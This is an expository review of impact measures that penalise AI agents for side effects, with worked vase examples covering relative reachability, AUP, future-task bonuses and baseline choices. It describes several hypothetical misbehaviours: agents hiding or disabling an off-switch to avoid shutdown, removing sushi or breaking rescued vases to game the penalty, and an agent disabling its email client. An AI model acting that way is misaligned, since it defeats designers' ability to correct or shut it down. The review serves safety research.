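# Impact measures for limiting the actions of AI agents in open-ended environments

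## What an impact measure is and why open-ended environments are difficult

An impact measure is a rule that scores how much an AI agent changes the world. Designers can subtract that score from the agent's reward for its task, so that if two plans do the task equally well, the agent prefers the one that changes less. Impact measures are meant for situations where designers cannot list in advance everything the agent should leave alone. Researchers have tried them mostly in small simulated worlds, and we don't yet know whether they could limit harmful actions on the internet or in a city.

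### A robot and a vase

The usual example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The robot earns reward only for getting the box to the other side. Going around the vase takes longer, so the robot will probably knock it over. The robot's learning has worked correctly, since this is the best way to earn the reward its designer wrote, but that reward includes no penalty for breaking the vase.

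The vocabulary for such cases comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. The agent is the program that chooses actions, in this case the robot's controller. After each action it receives a number called a reward, and it learns to choose the actions that bring in the most reward over time. The state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. It is complete in the sense that it contains enough information to predict what each action leads to, and knowing more about the past would not improve the prediction.

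A Markov decision process (MDP) combines these pieces and is the standard model of this kind of agent. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for taking each action in each state. The agent always knows which state it is in, though it may be very unsure what its next action will do.

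A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not require. The second condition matters because many tasks require breaking something. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares two examples. An agent can cross a room without breaking a vase if it takes a little longer, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. Breaking a vase and breaking eggs are both irreversible, so a ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however large the reward for making it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh, to a fixed constraint.

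In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) narrow the term further, counting only the side effects that would remain if the agent optimised its reward perfectly. Damage that a robot does while it is still learning is a separate problem called safe exploration.

### One penalty instead of a list

A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize the robot for breaking it. But there may be many kinds of "vase", as Amodei and colleagues put it. The robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can be sure of having thought of everything. A reward that covers only one aspect of a large environment leaves the agent indifferent to the rest, so it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

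Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem by splitting the ideal reward into two parts. The task part is fairly easy to write, since the designer built the agent for that task. The environment part has to cover everything else that could happen, and it is where most of the mistakes occur. They link this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI, which is that a formal description of an action has to cover what the action changes as well as everything it leaves unchanged.

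The hope of replacing the list with one general penalty predates the vase example. In *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Armstrong (2012) considered a superintelligent AI that sets out to fill the universe with paperclips. Its goal would be the most important fact anybody could know about the future. Armstrong reasoned conversely that an AI has reduced impact if the world with it differs little from the world without it. Such an AI would give people time to correct errors. Armstrong proposed giving the AI a limited goal, say a thousand paperclips, and a penalty for the difference between two forecasts, one in which its program runs and one in which a chance event erases the program first. Armstrong suggested comparing the forecasts on a huge range of measurements, including every country's GDP, the volume of sewage pumped through every city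 and the number of captioned cat pictures viewed each minute, but conceded that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while keeping all of these steady.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) argued in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that a working definition of low impact would make many carelessly written goals safe. Without one, people who want to make a goal such as "cure this person's cancer" safe tend to add clauses such as "don't kill anyone" and "don't imprison anyone", and they need more clauses as the AI grows more powerful. Amodei and colleagues had meanwhile applied the idea to ordinary machine learning under the name "impact regularizer". They hoped that one penalty could serve many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also gave a reason to expect that a penalty on change in general would catch mostly bad changes.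 People have already arranged their surroundings more or less to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better. This argument is persuasive for furniture, but it applies only on average and doesn't show whether any particular change is bad.

### The general form

Most proposals in the literature fit one formula:

new reward = task reward − λ × distance between the outcome and the baseline

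In notation close to that of Lindner and colleagues, the agent receives R(sₜ) − λ · d(sₜ, bₜ) at step t, where R is the reward the designer wrote, sₜ is the actual state, bₜ is the baseline state for the same moment, d is the distance between the two states, and λ is the weight on that distance. Other papers use different letters for λ (Krakovna and colleagues write β) but the same structure. The designer has to choose the baseline, the distance and λ, and can choose the baseline separately from the distance.

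The baseline defines what counts as no impact. The simplest candidate is the state of the room when the robot started work. But rooms also change by themselves. Somebody moves a chair or the water in the vase evaporates, and a comparison with the starting state counts these changes as the robot's impact. Many proposals therefore use a hypothetical baseline, the state the room would have reached by now if the robot had done nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein go back further and use a world in which nobody ever succeeded in switching the AI on. Both hypothetical baselines are meant to exclude whatever would have happened anyway and leave only what the agent caused.

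"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues assume a special action that has the same effect as turning the agent off for one step. This works for a robot standing on a floor, but Amodei and colleagues noted that stopping suddenly is not passive for a robot carrying a heavy box.

The distance sets the penalty for each departure from the baseline. It has to reflect how much a difference matters, because there is always some difference. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that everything an agent does or fails to do rearranges particles, and that the differences compound over time. A useful distance has to be small for differences that hardly matter, such as the US president's atoms ending up slightly to the left of where they would otherwise have been, and large for those that matter a great deal, such as the AI eliminating all humans.

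The result also depends on how the designer describes the state. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a spinning fan is constantly changing if the description includes the angle of its blades, but constant if it includes only "on" or "off". Two of the best-known measures, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, compare what the agent could still reach or achieve from each state, so they depend less on how different the descriptions of two states look.

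The last choice is the penalty strength, λ, which sets how heavily impact counts against task reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reaching the far side of the room earns 10 points and each step loses 1, that the straight path takes four steps and the detour six, and that breaking the vase on the straight path counts as a distance of 5. With λ at zero, the straight path scores 6 and the detour 4. The penalty lowers the straight path's score to 6 − 5λ, so the detour scores higher when λ is above 0.4. Now suppose a robot with the same λ earns 20 points for making an omelette, and the broken eggs also count as a distance of 5. Cooking scores 20 − 5λ and doing nothing scores zero, so the robot cooks only if λ is below 4. Any λ between 0.4 and 4 therefore makes the robot avoid the vase but still make the omelette.

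The range of λ that works in this example, 0.4 to 4, is wide because of the numbers chosen. Lindner and colleagues, citing Armstrong and Levinstein, warn that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely. A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it in steps until the agent does some work may skip the useful range, so that the agent goes from doing nothing to doing damage. In many versions λ also has to convert units, since reward and distance may be on different scales. A large enough task reward can also outweigh the penalty. If the omelette earned 2,000 points, no λ in that range would deter the robot from wrecking the kitchen to make it. For this reason Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on the task reward but not on the penalty.

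The formula is still used with much newer agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies it to agents that run on language models, subtracting a penalty of λ times a measured departure from a cautious default action. There is no penalty at λ = 0, and the agent always takes the default action if λ is high enough.

### From a grid of squares to an email account

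Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms divided into squares where the agent moves one square at a time. They call these environments simplistic and offer the results as a proof of concept. Gridworlds suit the formula very well. On a five-by-five grid with one vase, the agent can stand on any of 25 squares and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes 50 states. A computer can list all 50, give the agent the exact current state at every step, and calculate what would have happened if the agent had stood still.

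An open-ended environment is one where nobody can list every possible situation in advance or observe them all in full. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) put agents into a modest environment of this kind. Each agent was a language model with tools that ran continuously on its own virtual machine. It had files, a browser tool, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of a shell, a text interface that lets a user give a computer almost any command. Twenty researchers wrote to the agents over two weeks, and some tried hard to make the agents fail.

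A complete state of that environment would include every file on the machines, the contents of other people's mailboxes, what the twenty researchers remembered and intended, and whatever distant websites did with the agents' requests. In one case, an agent that was supposed to keep something confidential had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email client without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. Anybody looking at the machine could see one side effect, the loss of the email client. Whether the sensitive information still existed was also part of the state, but the agent had no reliable evidence about it.

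The main effect of even an ordinary action can go unobserved. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) train small language models to use tools more carefully. They class sending an email as irreversible because the recipients have read it, "even though the mailbox only gains a message". A distance measure that compared the mailbox before and after would show almost no change.

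The agent sees only some evidence about the state of its environment, which is called partial observability. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a large office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. The robot might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. It does best to keep a belief, which assigns a probability to every state it might be in, and to update that belief after each action and observation.

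In a small example, an agent is in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look alike. The agent starts by assigning a probability of one third to each of the lookalikes. It then tries to move east, which works nine times out of ten and otherwise sends it west. If it doesn't see the goal after moving, it assigns 10% to the first square, 45% to the second and 45% to the fourth. After a second try with the same result, the probability of the fourth square rises to about 74%. The calculation is exact, but it requires a full list of the squares and the probabilities of every move's outcomes and every observation in advance.

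Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, holds that existing impact measures are limited to relatively simple environments such as gridworlds. The paper's concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of an irreversible global catastrophe, and it names three difficulties for anyone who would use impact measures against that risk:

- The states of an open-ended environment are hard to define, and the distance in the formula needs two states to compare.
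- Agents can observe only a small part of the state, so they would have to estimate both the outcome and the baseline.
- Nobody can list everything that might directly cause a catastrophe, so a designer cannot name a set of features whose change would reliably give warning of one.

Armstrong and Amodei's group turned to impact measures because nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone. Osogami sees much the same ignorance as a reason the measures fail where the stakes are highest. They disagree about whether a general measure of change can detect a danger that its designers never thought of.

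## How the main measures calculate impact

Each measure defines the distance term in the general formula differently. Some compare descriptions of the world, and others compare what the agent could still do in it. This choice matters for unforeseen dangers because a measure can detect a danger only if the danger changes something being compared. A version of the vase problem small enough to check by hand shows the differences.

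### A vase in five states

A robot at A has to get to B, and a vase stands on the direct path. The robot can take the direct path in one step and break the vase, or go round through D in two steps and leave it intact. The example has five states. A, D and B are the robot's positions with the vase intact, and A′ and B′ are positions A and B with the vase broken. D with a broken vase is left out to keep the calculations short. The robot can reverse any move, but it can't mend the vase. Taking the direct path in either direction breaks the vase, so a robot that went round to B and then returned directly would end up at A′. The baseline is that the robot stays at A.

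Most of the measures also need a discount factor, γ, which makes distant results count for less than near ones. Here γ is 0.9, so a result worth 1 now is worth 0.9 if it takes one step to reach and 0.81 if it takes two. A result the robot can never reach is worth 0.

### Billions of features

Armstrong and Levinstein use X for the event that the AI turns on and ¬X for their baseline, in which it doesn't. To make ¬X a real possibility, they imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal.

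As in Armstrong's 2012 proposal, the designer then picks things to measure, in this case millions if not billions of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Write V for one complete set of values of all these variables. Two worlds with the same V count as the same world, however differently their atoms are arranged. For every possible V, the AI estimates how probable it is with the AI on and with the AI off. The penalty is the largest gap:

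R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The AI's task score is reduced by μR, where μ is their letter for λ.

In the vase example, suppose the only variable is whether the vase is whole, and that a cat would break it 2% of the time anyway. If the robot takes the direct path, the vase is certain to break, so the gap is 0.98. If it takes the detour, the chance stays at 2% and the gap is zero. If the robot's position is added as a second variable, the measure barely distinguishes the two paths. A robot that is off stays at A and a robot that is on ends at B, so the detour scores 0.98 and the direct path scores 1. Armstrong and Levinstein anticipate this kind of problem and exclude variables tied too closely to X. They exclude the AI's own electricity consumption, for example, but allow the whole county's if the AI's share is indistinguishable from noise.

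The formula compares forecasts, which addresses an old worry that trivial actions can have large, unpredictable effects. Suppose an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter then swings a very close election. The effect is large, but nobody could have predicted it, so the two forecasts barely differ and the penalty stays low. The variables also don't need careful definitions. The closing numbers of the Shanghai exchange could be defined as whatever comes out of a particular wire, since the same definition applies to both worlds.

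A gap between two probabilities can never exceed 1, however. A robot that was certain to burn the house down would score 1, hardly more than the 0.98 for the vase. This fits badly with Armstrong and Levinstein's general plan, which puts no upper bound on the penalty. They do mention that softer versions of the maximum might work. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review that puts most of these measures into one notation, give a version that compares the values of the variables themselves:

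D = E[ max over i of |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(b)| ]

Here φᵢ is the i-th variable, s the actual state, b the baseline state and E the expected value. This distance does grow with the size of the change, but the designer now needs a common scale for variables as different as air pressure and share prices. Physical size is a poor scale. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument of Armstrong's in which an AI notices that its actions have tipped the Earth slightly off balance and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison.

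Armstrong and Levinstein want so many variables because each added variable multiplies the number of combinations, and the AI has to keep all the variables close to the baseline at once. They hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. An AI already in control of the world could hold them all steady, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

### Whether anyone could tell that the AI was on

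The next proposal needs no list of variables. If all of today's evidence can't settle whether a particular person lived in London in the 19th century, that person probably had very little impact. The same test can apply to an AI, by asking whether an ideal reasoner with access to everything in a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years after the start signal, could tell if the AI had ever turned on.

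Such a reasoner might always be able to tell, however careful the AI had been. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore measure how much evidence the reasoner needs. The reasoner receives a random fraction ρ of all the data in the slice, and ρ rises from zero until the evidence favours one hypothesis over the other by an expected ratio of more than 10 to 1:

R = the smallest ρ at which the expected value of P(data | X) / P(data | ¬X), or of its inverse, exceeds 10

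They call the figure of 10 somewhat arbitrary. An AI that remakes the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample is enough to detect it. An AI that changes little leaves few traces, so detecting it takes a larger sample. A large R therefore means a *small* impact, the opposite of R in the earlier formula. Subtracting μR with this R would reward the AI for conspicuous behaviour, so the designer has to reverse the sign.

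If the data in the vase example recorded only the vase, and no cat was around, the reasoner could not detect the detour no matter how much of the data it read. It would detect the direct path as soon as its sample included the vase. If the data also recorded the robot's position, the reasoner could detect either route from a single observation of B.

The same paper contains a less famous measure that is closer to later ones. It uses a large set of utility functions, which are rules for scoring how good a world is, and a large set of facts about the world. For each utility function and any selection of the facts, the AI calculates how much the expected score changes with the knowledge that the AI is on. The penalty is the largest change. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest having the AI, or another superintelligence, choose a class of functions likely to include everything humans care about,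 and adding others in case of gaps. This measure concerns how the world is expected to turn out, whereas relative reachability and AUP concern what the agent would be able to bring about.

### Relative reachability

A simple way to score irreversible change is to measure how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. From B, the robot can return to A with the vase intact in two steps, which is worth 0.81, so the penalty is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. From B′ it can never return, so the penalty is 1. Once the robot has broken one vase, the penalty is at its maximum, so further irreversible actions, such as breaking a second vase, do not increase it.

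*Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) is the first version of the paper with the omelette. It avoids this problem by counting every state that the agent might want to reach but no longer can. A room with two vases has four states. Breaking the first vase puts two of them out of reach, the one where both vases are whole and the one where only the second is broken. Breaking the second vase puts a third state out of reach, so the penalty rises from 2 to 3 instead of staying the same.

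The calculation has three steps. The agent works out how easily it could reach each state x from where it is now, and then how easily it could have reached x from the baseline state. It adds up the losses and ignores the gains. Krakovna and colleagues use the term coverage for the ease of reaching a state:

C(s; x) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and N is the number of steps it takes to get from s to x. The penalty is then

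d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × sum over all states x of max(C(b; x) − C(s; x), 0)

where |S| is the number of states. The 2018 version adds up the losses without dividing by |S|. Naiff and Goel's version takes the average, as here. For the vase, the baseline state b is A:

| State to reach | From A | From B′ | Loss at B′ | From B | Loss at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
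| B | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
| A′ | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B′ | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Total | | | 2.71 | | 0.28 |
| Divided by 5 | | | **0.542** | | **0.056** |

The penalty for ending at B′ is nearly ten times the penalty for ending at B. The small penalty at B arises only because the robot has moved, and is now two steps from A and two steps instead of one from B′. The measure counts a loss of 0.09 for B′, even though nobody wants the vase broken, because it contains no information about which states people want. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, which human feedback could help set.

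When γ is 1, the penalty no longer depends on distance and covers only irreversible losses. The penalty for B′ is then 0.6, because three of the five states are permanently unreachable, and the penalty for B is 0. The lower γ also penalizes reversible changes that take time to undo.

This version penalizes the agent at every step, with inaction as the baseline. A robot that stops at B′ is still penalized 0.542 at each step for the same broken vase.

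### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces the list of states with a list of goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) assumes that the designer's reward is probably wrong somewhere and that the designer will correct it later. That correction helps very little if the agent has already done damage, for example if a factory robot has wrecked expensive equipment.

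The agent should stay able to pursue the correct goal, which nobody has yet written down. Turner and colleagues approach this indirectly, by having the agent preserve its ability to pursue a varied set of goals. A single action can hinder many goals. Damaging equipment that can make many kinds of widget sets back every goal that depends on it, and spilling paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. If abilities are connected in this way, an agent that stays able to pursue the goals in the set will usually stay able to pursue the correct one too, even if the correct one isn't in the set. Turner and colleagues drew the goals at random, and five were enough in their gridworlds.

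These are the auxiliary goals. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued goal i as well as it could. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty compares the action with doing nothing at that same moment:

Penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

In the vase example, suppose the only auxiliary goal is "be at A with the vase intact". Reaching it gives a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each step the robot still has to travel after its action. If the robot does nothing, it is already at A and the goal's value is 1. If it takes the direct path, it can never achieve the goal, so the value falls to 0 and the penalty is 1. If it steps to D, it is one step away from A, so the value is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.1. The second step of the detour, from D to B, lowers the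 value from 0.9 to 0.81 and adds a penalty of 0.09. Once at B or B′, the robot can stay there without further penalty, because staying is the same as doing nothing.

In an example this small, the penalty depends heavily on the choice of auxiliary goal. If the only auxiliary goal were to be at B with the vase broken, the penalty would be 0.1 for the direct path and 0.09 for the first step of the detour, so it would hardly reflect the broken vase.

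The raw penalty also depends on units. Suppose that "be at A with the vase intact" paid 1 for every step the robot spent at A, instead of paying once. Nothing in the room would have changed, but breaking the vase would now cost 9 and the first step of the detour 0.9. Turner and colleagues correct for this by dividing by what the agent could achieve if it did nothing:

Scale(s) = sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

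R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

With a reward at every step, the scale at A is 10, and the two penalties become 0.9 and 0.09. With a single reward, the scale is 1 and the penalties stay at 1 and 0.1, so the two versions now nearly agree. The designer can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action.

Once the vase breaks, the robot's single auxiliary goal has a value of zero whatever the robot does, so the scaled formula divides zero by zero. Turner and colleagues therefore allow this way of scaling only if every auxiliary reward is strictly positive everywhere.

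Now suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching B, with or without the vase. With the scaled penalties, the direct path is worth 1 − λ. The detour has a scaled penalty of 0.1 at each of its two steps, so the detour is worth 0.9 − 0.19λ after discounting. The robot prefers the detour when λ is above about 0.12, and it stays at A when λ is above about 4.7. In most of Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the run ends when the agent reaches its goal. The agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal after that, so the penalty for finishing equals the whole scale and the net reward is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, that agent never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be.

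### Counting losses or counting gains

Naiff and Goel write relative reachability and AUP as two cases of one "value difference" formula:

d(s, b) = sum over goals r of w_r × f(V_r(b) − V_r(s))

V_r(s) is how well the agent could do at goal r starting from state s, b is the baseline state, and w_r is the weight on that goal. The function f converts a difference in ability into a penalty.

Relative reachability has one goal per state, "get to x", and gives each goal weight 1/|S|. Its function f(z) = max(z, 0) counts losses and ignores gains. AUP uses goals the designer chooses, with weights set by the scaling term, and its function f(z) = |z| counts both gains and losses. Turner and colleagues had already described relative reachability as a special case of AUP, but that holds only if the absolute value in AUP's penalty can be replaced with a function that penalizes only losses.

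The table for relative reachability shows the effect of changing only f. If gains in reachability count as well as losses, the penalty for B′ rises from 0.542 to 0.58, because the robot has come closer to both of the states with a broken vase. The penalty for B, where the robot spared the vase, doubles from 0.056 to 0.112, partly because the robot has come closer to B, which was the goal of its task.

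Turner and colleagues penalize an agent for gains in its ability to achieve auxiliary goals, as well as for losses. They admit that penalizing gains "seems confusing" at first, since nobody minds if the agent becomes better able to pursue the correct goal. Their reason is that the designer must remain able to correct the agent. Suppose an agent expects to be shut down if it does nothing, and that it could hide in the factory instead. An agent that has been shut down can achieve almost nothing, so hiding increases its ability to achieve nearly every auxiliary goal. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding. A penalty on both gains and losses does, and it also applies if the agent shuts itself down without being asked to.

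More generally, the penalty on gains discourages the agent from acquiring power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Naiff and Goel argue that this is also useful because a very powerful agent can do a great deal while keeping all its options open, so a penalty on losses restrains it less as it grows stronger. If the robot in the example learned to mend vases in one step, the loss penalty for breaking one would nearly vanish. AUP would also penalize the action that gave the robot this skill, if the skill helped with some auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati add that the absolute value helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

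The simple formula can miss a gain that takes more than one step to appear. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. With γ at 0.9, disabling the switch at once is worth 10. Waiting one step is worth 9, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though staying on is worth 10 and being off is worth nothing. To fix this, Turner and colleagues have the agent use a model of its environment to imagine disabling the switch and then doing nothing for several steps, and compare that with doing nothing throughout. The agent stays on in the first case and is shut down in the second, so the penalty becomes large.

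### Future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else later in the same place. If it breaks a vase now, it can't put flowers in it later. They therefore give the agent a bonus for being ready for its next task, whatever that turns out to be.

At each step, there is a probability of 1 − γ that the current task ends, which is 10% in the vase example. A future task i is then drawn at random. Each future task is to reach some state, all states are equally likely, and success pays 1, discounted by the number of steps it takes. The bonus is

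r(s) = β × D(s) × sum over i of F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

where F(i) is the probability of task i and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps needed to complete it from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ if it hasn't. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter, and Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest value that still lets the agent do its current task. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, the bonus would reduce to a plain reward for reversibility.

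When β is 1, a robot that finishes at B′ gets a bonus of 0.38 because it can complete only two of the five possible tasks. The bonus is 0.884 at both A and B, so the detour's only disadvantage is the extra time it takes.

But this bonus also pays the agent for preventing changes that have nothing to do with it. Once somebody has eaten a meal, no future task can involve the food, so the agent has a reason to take the plate away. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this, at least where nothing is left to chance, by adding an imaginary second agent that starts from the baseline state. Both agents attempt the future task, and the real one gets its payment only when both have arrived. The value of a task becomes

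E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(b))]

so the slower of the two sets the payment. A task that would have been impossible anyway now pays nothing whatever the real agent does, and saving the food earns no bonus.

With the second agent at A, the robot's bonus is 0.884 if it stays at A, 0.828 at B and 0.342 at B′. The bonus is therefore 0.056 lower at B than at A, and 0.542 lower at B′. These differences exactly equal the relative reachability penalties. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same incentives in deterministic environments.

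The future-tasks measure and relative reachability no longer match when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose the real agent and the imaginary one start from the same state, and a task takes each of them either one step or three, with equal probability and independently. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected value of the task is 0.815 for each agent. The future-tasks bonus is only 0.772, because it depends on whichever agent finishes later, and both finish in one step only a quarter of the time. Relative reachability compares the two expected values, which are equal, so it records no loss.

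### Paying only for the final state

Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends Well*, return to comparing states directly, but they change when the agent pays. In Naiff and Goel's notation, the penalty for one step is

γ × d(sₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ, bₜ)

where d is any distance between the actual state and the baseline state. The agent pays when its distance from the baseline grows and gets a refund when the distance shrinks.

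Suppose d is 1 when the vase is broken and 0 when it is whole. On the direct path, breaking the vase adds a penalty of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Each further step with the broken vase adds 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, which slightly lowers the total. The intermediate distances cancel, so if the agent starts at the baseline and stops after T steps, its total discounted penalty is γᵀ times its final distance from the baseline. Griffin and colleagues prove that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact.

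Temporary changes therefore add no net penalty. If the robot opens a door, a change with a distance of 1, it receives a penalty of 0.9. If it closes the door on the next step, it gets back 1, which is worth 0.9 after discounting, so the two cancel. The same formula gives a lasting change only a small penalty if the run is long. After twenty steps, γᵀ is about 0.12, so the penalty for a broken vase, discounted to the start, is only about 0.12, although the discount shrinks a task reward at the twentieth step by a similar factor.

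### What each measure needs

Each measure replaces the list of harms with other inputs.

| Measure | What the designer supplies | What the agent has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature comparison (Armstrong and Levinstein) | Millions or billions of variables, and a chance event that could have left the AI off | The probability of each combination of values, with and without the AI |
| Detectability (Armstrong and Levinstein) | A slice of the future and a threshold for detection | What an ideal reasoner would conclude from samples of that slice |
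| Relative reachability (Krakovna and colleagues) | The set of states and a baseline | How easily it can get from any state to any other, and where inaction would have led |
| AUP (Turner and colleagues) | Auxiliary goals and an action that counts as doing nothing | How well it could achieve each goal after acting and after waiting |
| Future tasks (Krakovna and colleagues) | A probability for each future task and a default way of behaving | How many steps each task takes from the actual state and from the baseline state |
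| Distance-impact penalty (Griffin and colleagues) | A distance between states and a baseline | The distance from the baseline at each step |

Relative reachability needs the most complete knowledge of the environment. The five-state example has 25 pairs of states, and a 50-state gridworld has 2,500. Krakovna and colleagues computed their penalties with full knowledge of the gridworlds and wrote that the ideal form of the measure is intractable in more complex environments. They proposed using a set of representative states instead. An agent still learning about its environment would then receive no penalty for cutting off states it didn't yet know about.

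They also defined a looser kind of coverage for large environments, in which the agent gets partial credit for reaching a state similar to x. An exact match earns 1, and a state at distance δ from x earns e^−δ, so a distance of 1 earns about 0.37. The designer therefore has to specify how similar any two states are. Relative reachability had not required this, because it compared what the agent could reach.

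AUP needs less, because in its simplest version the agent learns the Q-values by trial and error, without a model that predicts what its actions do. After each move, it updates its estimates for the task and for every auxiliary goal. It needs a model only to catch delayed effects such as the disabled off-switch. Griffin and colleagues' penalty also works with model-free learning methods. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent only has to remember that state, but an inaction baseline still requires some way to obtain the state that inaction would have produced.

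Nearly every measure in the table also depends on some version of the agent doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper that the right default behaviour may not be obvious in many settings, and they leave the choice to later work.

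## What the penalty rewards the agent for doing

An agent penalised for its impact will lower the measured impact in whatever way gives up the least reward from its task. Often that means avoiding damage, for example by walking around a vase instead of knocking it over. Researchers have looked for exceptions by constructing small examples and working out which behaviour would score best. A single example can refute the claim that a penalty is safe in general, but it can't show how often a deployed agent would face the same situation. Most of the known exceptions depend on the baseline, and baselines that fix one tend to fail on another.

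### Taking away the sushi

If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty also counts lasting changes that the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and needs the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. Once the customer has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can avoid a penalty by taking the dish away. In a gridworld version, agents with no penalty mostly left the sushi alone, but relative reachability and AUP penalties measured from the starting state caused agents to remove the dish before the customer could eat it.

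Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The cruder penalty, based on how hard it is to return to the starting state, passed the sushi test only because the moving belt made a return impossible. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum whatever the agent did and had no influence on its choices.

The inaction baseline fixes this by comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline did nearly as well as possible in the restaurant.

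Outside a gridworld, it is less clear what would have happened without the agent. Armstrong and Levinstein note that if the signal to start their AI failed, people would probably try again, and the "AI off" world would soon contain a running AI. They suggest making the AI ignore such attempts but don't work out the details. They would also seal the AI in a box, mainly so that nobody can see whether it is on. Its visible effects would then come only from its decisions.

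### Rescuing a vase and putting it back

In another case from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase is moving along a belt and will break when it falls off the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. But the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline at every step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1 per step and 15 steps remain. The agent's total penalty is 15 if it leaves the vase safe, but only about 2 if it puts the vase back on the belt to break two steps later. It keeps its 50 points either way, so it puts the vase back.

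This behaviour is called offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues observed it when they tested this case using relative reachability with a discount factor below 1. With a discount factor of 1 and a penalty only on losses, the agent left the vase safely off the belt. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so under that version the rescue incurred no penalty for the agent to offset.

Offsetting an old change could do more damage than offsetting a recent one. Naiff and Goel point out that other people may have made decisions that depend on what the agent did long ago, and reversing it could hurt them badly.

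AUP avoids this because it compares each action with doing nothing at that same step, which Turner and colleagues call the stepwise inaction baseline. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so putting it back adds a further penalty. The penalty for each action applies once, at the same step as any reward for it. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent did not put the vase back under any of the penalties that used this baseline. Later work, including *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), has kept the baseline for the same reasons.

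### Doing nothing on a bend

The stepwise baseline assumes that doing nothing is safe from every state the agent passes through. This assumption fails for a self-driving car on a winding road, which will crash if it stops steering. Krakovna and colleagues observe that the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since doing nothing would have caused a crash that spilled it anyway.

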